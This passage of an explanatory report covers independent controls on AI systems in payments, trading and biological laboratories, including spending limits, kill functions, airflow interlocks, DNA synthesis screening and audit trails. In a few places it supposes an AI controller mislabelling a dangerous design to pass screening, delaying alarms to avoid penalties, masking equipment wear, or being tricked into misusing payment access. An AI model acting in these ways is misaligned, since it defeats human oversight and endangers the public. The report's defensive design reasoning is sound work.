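| Hours | Mostly when exchanges are open | Day and night, all year |
| Before completion | The firm can cancel an unexecuted order | The sender usually cannot withdraw an accepted instruction |
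| After completion | The exchange may cancel an obvious error, or the firm can trade out of the position | The sender generally has to ask for the money back |
| Typical loss from a mistake | Part of the value | Up to the whole value |

US trades settle after one day, but a firm has no general right to cancel a trade in that time. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, those with the most extreme price moves. However, a firm that buys $1 million of the wrong shares can resell them. At Knight's rate of loss, it would lose $69,000, whereas it could lose the full amount of a $1 million payment to a thief.

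An AI controller that makes payments needs tighter limits than one that trades. Under EU rules for instant payments, banks must let customers set a maximum amount per day or per payment. The bank enforces this limit, so it is independent of a customer's AI agent as long as the agent has no login that can change it. Suppose an agent wrongly sends 100 payments of €900 a minute. A limit of €1,000 per payment would not block any of them, but a daily limit of €20,000 would stop the agent after 22 payments, or about 13 seconds.

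It is best to stop a payment before the bank accepts it. A company could hold every payment to a new recipient for a day, which gives staff time to phone the recipient on a number that did not come from the agent. The safe state is then a queue of waiting payments, but it is safe only for a while because wages and debts still fall due. Staff therefore need to be able to release urgent payments by hand.

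### How much authority AI agents have

Conventional algorithms, some of which use machine learning, already trade without a person approving each order. Agents built on language models seem to have much less freedom. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, found little evidence of fully autonomous trading with generative AI. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from June, describes firms exploring the use of agents to scan news, generate trading signals and prepare orders.

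In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial-sector respondents reported active use of agents, according to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. But 29% were only running pilots, and agents' uses include customer service and back-office work, so the 52% figure does not show how many agents can move money.

A bank described in the FSB's draft uses an AI agent more cautiously. The agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules, and human analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The bank reports that fraud losses fell by more than 20% over a year, though other changes may have contributed.

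In 2025 Visa and Mastercard announced services that let AI agents pay by card for consumers, and Google published a protocol in which the customer signs a digital "mandate" that states what the agent may buy. The seller or bank can check a purchase against the signed mandate, which the agent cannot alter. This offers little protection if the mandate is vague, and someone else could still trick a payment agent with broad access into misusing it, which is known as the "confused deputy" problem.

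In its non-binding draft, the FSB suggests requiring human approval or two authorisations for payments above a certain value, and giving agents no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment. The approval threshold should apply to the total as well as to each payment, because an agent could otherwise split €100,000 into 11 payments that are each below €10,000. The final version, published on 15 October 2026, is firmer but also non-binding. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warns that agents may act "outside intended boundaries".

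### Shared models and shared suppliers

A limit on each firm cannot prevent many firms from making the same move. If 30 firms each stay within a $100 million limit but their AI controllers all sell the same bond, up to $3 billion of it reaches the market at once. The FSB warns that shared models, data and infrastructure could produce this kind of herding, and that a few companies dominate the supply of cloud services, hardware and foundation models. Buying from several suppliers may not help much, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

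In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also raised the possibility that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, which comes close to describing a disobedient AI controller. A March 2025 report by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, listed dependence on a few outside suppliers among the main risks of AI.

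The FSB's chair has since addressed attacks and outages. *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warned of a possible disorderly fall in markets and of the risks from frontier AI. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bailey wants firms to prepare for disruption that hits several of them, or a technology they share, at the same time.

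These warnings describe plausible mechanisms, but nobody has yet measured how similarly AI traders would act in a crisis. Regulators could start by running firms' models through the same simulated crisis and comparing their orders. More simply, a firm can ask whether its trading model and risk checks would both fail if a single supplier failed.

### When stopping makes things worse

Market makers are firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, and other traders rely on them. If their kill functions all act at once, these buyers disappear when sellers most need them. A trading halt can have a similar effect, because investors who fear being trapped may rush to sell before it begins.

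The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is the best evidence for the first problem. According to the joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator, prices fell so fast that many firms' automated systems paused, as their designers intended. Some firms then resumed trading cautiously and others withdrew. With so few offers left, over 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier, some at a penny a share. Each pause could be sensible for the firm and still harm the market as a whole.

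China's experience in January 2016 illustrates the second problem. A new rule paused the stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market reached 7% within about two minutes of reopening from the pause, and the trading day lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues give a theoretical explanation, in which nearing a halt makes prices more volatile and the halt itself more likely.

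Other halts have worked well. During the flash crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in its main stock index future for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards. US markets paused four times in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the pauses had calmed trading without causing harm. But the group's own members operated the system it was judging, and no one can know how those days would have gone without the pauses. China's two limits were unusually close together, so the failure there is better evidence against that design than against halts in general.

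The kill function should therefore be selective, though a firm should still stop a runaway algorithm like Knight's, which was distorting prices for other traders, without delay. A market maker should be able to stop one faulty algorithm and leave the others running, or switch to a simple fallback controller that offers to trade in small amounts within fixed limits. If the firm cannot tell which algorithm is at fault, it should stop them all.

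## Biological laboratories and production plants

Biological sites face two separate hazards. The first is loss of containment, in which dangerous material that staff are allowed to handle escapes from the site. A virus that has escaped cannot be recalled. The second is the production of something that nobody should make, which can happen even when every fan and filter works. A site needs barriers against both hazards, because containment equipment does not detect what people are producing and order screening does not detect a broken fan.

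### Keeping the air moving inwards

A high-containment laboratory keeps its air pressure below that of the corridor outside. Its exhaust fan removes more air than its supply fan delivers, and the difference flows in through gaps around the doors. Any germs in the air therefore tend to stay inside until the exhaust carries them to a filter, usually a HEPA filter, which removes at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across. Staff do the riskiest work in safety cabinets, which also draw air inwards and filter what they discharge, as the University of Nevada, Reno's *Laboratory Ventilation for Biosafety* explains. Some cabinets discharge through the building's exhaust fan, so if that fan fails, containment can weaken in both the cabinet and the room.

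People enter through two doors with a small room between them, and an interlock lets only one door open at a time. The interlock needs an emergency release so that people can escape a fire. Effluent treatment uses heat or chemicals to make liquid waste safe before it reaches the sewer. The safest arrangement is to treat the waste in batches and keep the outlet shut until a separate instrument confirms that the treatment worked.

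The main US biosafety manual is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, from the CDC, the national public health agency. It says that a failure must not reverse the airflow at the containment barrier of a laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels. The manual is advisory, but some organisations treat it as binding. In Tradeline's *Getting BSL-3 Labs to Pass Failure Scenario Requirements* (2014), an architect says the requirement has caused problems, mostly in failure tests, since the previous edition introduced it.

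Suppose a laboratory's exhaust fan removes 1,000 cubic metres of air an hour and its supply fan delivers 900, so 100 flow in through gaps. The exhaust fan then loses power and slows evenly to a stop over 20 seconds. After two seconds it removes less than 900, and if the supply fan is still at full speed, air starts to flow out of the laboratory. No operator could respond in time, so an interlock has to cut the supply as soon as the exhaust weakens, for example with a spring-loaded flap that closes the supply duct within a second.

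### What a building-management AI may adjust

These laboratories use a lot of energy because they usually discard air that they have just heated or cooled. An AI controller could reasonably save some of this energy by slowing the supply and exhaust fans by 20% at night. The exhaust fan would then remove 800 cubic metres of air an hour and the supply fan would deliver 720, so air would still flow inwards.

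The order of the two commands matters. If the exhaust slows first, it removes 800 while the supply still delivers 900, and air flows out until the supply slows too. A command gateway that checked only the starting and final settings would not detect this, because both are safe. It should also require the supply to slow down first and, in the morning, the exhaust to speed up first.

Like any trip, the pressure alarm and the fan interlock must work independently of the AI controller, with their own sensor and settings that the controller cannot change. Pressure changes briefly whenever somebody opens a door, and a controller rewarded for avoiding false alarms could learn to wait longer before sounding the alarm. A ball in a sloping tube through the laboratory wall is a useful extra check. It moves with the air, so anyone at the door can see the direction of flow without relying on power or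 software.

A capable AI controller can also hide slow deterioration. Tradeline points out that the pressure needed to keep air flowing inwards depends on how tightly the room is sealed. As a door seal wears, the controller can hold the same pressure by running the exhaust fan harder. The pressure display stays normal while the fan's spare capacity shrinks, so staff should also track fan speed and regularly test the room for leaks.

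| Barrier | What the AI controller may do | What it must not control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airflow | Adjust temperature and total airflow within fixed limits | The pressure alarm, the fan interlock or the minimum inflow |
| Filters | Forecast when staff should replace them | The result of a leak test |
| Doors | Use door records to predict when rooms will be empty | The interlock or the emergency release |
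| Effluent treatment | Schedule batches for cheap hours | The outlet valve or the instrument that confirms treatment |

Owners should repeat the failure test with the AI controller's settings, because a building that passed at full airflow might fail at the night setting. Little public evidence exists on how often AI controls ventilation in high-containment laboratories or how well it performs, so the case for this division is based on engineering reasoning rather than accident data.

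### Pirbright

In 2007, in an incident that did not involve AI, the livestock disease foot-and-mouth escaped from a site at Pirbright in Surrey, England. The government's Institute for Animal Health and the drug company Merial both worked with the virus there. Merial treated its waste water and then sent it through the site's drains to the institute's plant for final treatment, so the waste was supposed to be treated twice before it left the site.

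The drains between the two treatments leaked. In HSE's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007), which announced the final report of the official investigation, the agency's chief executive said that live virus had probably entered the drains in waste water. According to the fuller statement in VetClick's *Leaky Drain Led To Foot And Mouth Outbreak* (2007), the virus then probably leaked into the surrounding soil. Building's *Final report says construction activities near the effluent drainage system caused contamination* reports that construction vehicles had "relatively unrestricted access" to the area. Some probably carried contaminated soil off the site, along a road that passed the first infected farm.

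HSE thought that the virus had probably entered the drains from Merial's facilities, but could not be certain which laboratory was responsible. It also found that Merial had met its duty to pre-treat the waste, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007). Pre-treatment did not have to destroy all the virus, because the final treatment would destroy the rest. The drain therefore had to keep live virus from escaping, which made it a barrier shared by both organisations.

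Suppose each treatment leaves 1% of the virus alive. Together they should leave 0.01%. If 2% of the water leaks out between them, the share that escapes alive is

0.01 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.0003

or 0.03%, three times the figure on paper. Two-thirds of it goes into the soil, where a better final treatment would make no difference.

Spratt (2007) also reviewed the site independently, and The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth* reports that Spratt called inspection and record-keeping there "complacent". Oversight also had a shared dependency, because the government department that licensed the site was a major customer of the institute.

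An AI controller at the final treatment plant could not have treated water that leaked from the drain on the way there. Comparing the volume that left the laboratories with the volume that reached the plant might have exposed the leak, but rain can seep into a broken drain and replace the lost water, so somebody still has to inspect the pipe with a camera or a pressure test.

### From design to product

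The second hazard calls for checks on what a laboratory makes. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system for an improved detergent enzyme, and an automated laboratory will produce it. A safe order could pass through these steps:

1. **Design.** The AI writes a DNA sequence for the enzyme and submits it as a file.
2. **Screening.** A separate service compares the sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. It can then pass, hold or reject the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes.
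3. **Authorisation.** A named person reads the screening result directly from the service and signs the order with a login that the AI does not hold.
4. **Production.** The equipment checks that the file's hash matches the approved one and refuses any other job. Staff load only the materials that the job needs.

The material limit works like the small chlorine pump at the water works. A machine that holds enough material for 20 samples cannot make 2,000, whatever commands it receives. The limit does not prevent the machine from making 20 unacceptable samples, so it cannot replace screening.

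The screener must not rely on evidence supplied by the AI that designed the sequence. If the screener relies on the AI's label, such as "detergent enzyme", a mistaken AI would repeat its mistake in the label, and a disobedient one could choose a label that would pass. The screener should read the same file that will go to the machine, use a database that the AI cannot edit, and confirm the customer's identity from outside records.

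A person should review each rejection, and the equipment should accept no further jobs from that AI until the review is complete. This is stricter than the gateway for a pump, where an AI controller can safely learn its limits from refusals because the permitted range is harmless by design. Biological equipment needs the stricter rule because repeated attempts to pass its screen are themselves a warning.

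In drug production, the quality control unit is a later barrier that protects patients from a bad batch. US manufacturing rules give it the authority to approve or reject materials and finished products. Quarantine is a convenient safe state because a batch can usually wait there while the unit tests it. The unit needs samples and instruments separate from those of a production AI.

### What AI-run laboratories have done

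The best-documented example is a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, announced in February 2026 in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*. The companies connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory to find cheaper ways of making protein without living cells. According to R&D World, GPT-5 analysed data, formed hypotheses and designed experiments, while robots handled the liquids and took the measurements.

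The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the cost of the reaction ingredients for a benchmark protein fell from $698 to $422 a gram. The research paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, also reports a 27% increase in protein per litre.

R&D World says the six months of work needed "minimal human intervention", but the Hindustan Times notes that people still had to keep the laboratory running. Both can be true, because the AI's independence lay in choosing the experiments. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. In *Robin*, a 2025 system from the research organisation FutureHouse, AI agents proposed experiments and analysed the results, but people did the laboratory work.

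The safeguard described in the GPT-5 paper's abstract is a set of automatic checks that each experiment was properly specified. These checks can reject a design with a missing quantity, but they do not cover whether the product should be made at all. This gap mattered little in the project because the product was a harmless benchmark protein. Public accounts of the project focus on cost and yield, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a separate barrier would stop a dangerous design.

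A person could not have meaningfully approved all 36,000 mixtures, which would have taken 600 hours at one minute each. Approving each of the six rounds as a batch would be practical if the equipment enforced fixed limits on ingredients and quantities. A new kind of product, or an ingredient outside the approved list, should need separate approval.

### Screening law in late 2026

The United States first issued voluntary guidance on synthesis screening in 2010. It later tied screening to federal research funding, and a presidential order in May 2025 called for a replacement policy, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

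NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, summarises a new US policy on DNA screening in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and use a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

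Several of its features make screening more independent. NIST will test screeners and suppliers instead of accepting their own assurances, and screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, and AI-run laboratories need this control built into the equipment. Limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST has verified.

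The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into one law that covers every supplier. Researchers, technologists and former officials made a similar demand in June in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The rules on containment are also fragmented. Legis1 (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service found that no single federal law enforces biosafety and biosecurity beyond a programme for listed pathogens and toxins.

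Britain's rules are weaker. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (October 2024) is voluntary. Ministers are considering a law, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025, but the draft is not binding unless EU lawmakers adopt it.

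American rules may still influence practice elsewhere. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the US market. ChinaTalk reports that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and calls for putting screening on the agenda of the US–China talks on AI.

### Audit trails under 21 CFR Part 11

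Since 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required something close to an independent action log. Its rule 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that companies must keep under FDA regulations, such as production records for medicines. Systems must use secure, computer-generated audit trails that "independently record" when operators create, change or delete a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, so if a technician corrects a weight from 5.2 to 5.0 grams, an inspector must be able to see both figures and the time of the correction.

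The FDA wrote the rule for human operators, and "independently" mainly means that the person entering the data does not also write the audit trail. The same software package can usually handle both the data entry and the audit trail. If an AI controller runs that software, the audit trail should move to a system that the controller cannot write to. The rule does not require Merkle trees or outside witnesses, so an owner who wants stronger evidence of tampering has to add them.

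Part 11 also requires each electronic signature to belong to only one person, so an AI controller that approved a production step with a technician's signature would defeat the purpose of the rule. The rule also requires checks that only authorised people can sign a record or operate a system and, where appropriate, that steps happen in the permitted order. A command gateway could perform both checks.

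In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would not normally enforce some Part 11 requirements, including those on audit trails, although companies must still meet the record-keeping duties in its other regulations. Part 11 also generally does not cover early research that produces no records for the FDA. A laboratory like the one GPT-5 used may therefore have no legal duty to keep an audit trail, even when its AI makes more decisions than an AI in a drug factory.

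### What the barriers cost research

Screening an order takes little work when software passes it automatically. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 orders a month and an expert spends two hours on each one that the software flags. If the software flags 1%, the reviews take 200 hours, or an average of just over a minute per order received. If it flags 5%, they take 1,000 hours, and 500 customers wait for an answer. Better screening software would therefore improve security and reduce delays for researchers.

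Delay may matter more in an AI-run laboratory, which can design its next experiment within minutes. A two-day review before each of six rounds would add 12 days, or about 7%, to a six-month project. Reviewing only new products and materials would add less delay, since many rounds just change the proportions of already approved ingredients.

王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomes the US policy but expects it to greatly increase the workload of institutions' biosafety staff. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money to do its part in time. If reviewers are overloaded, the policy could impose its full burden but provide less protection than intended.

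The benefits are much harder to measure. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), which argues for mandatory screening, cites a UK analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. Any such ratio depends on estimates of very rare disasters. If screening costs £10 million a year and a disaster would cost £10 billion, screening pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can observe a change that small, so the estimate depends on judgement.

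In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate customers keep cheap and easy access. They also want to keep bad actors uncertain about which orders would get through. This limits what outsiders can learn about how well the barrier works, so a regulator should see the detailed test results even if the public cannot.
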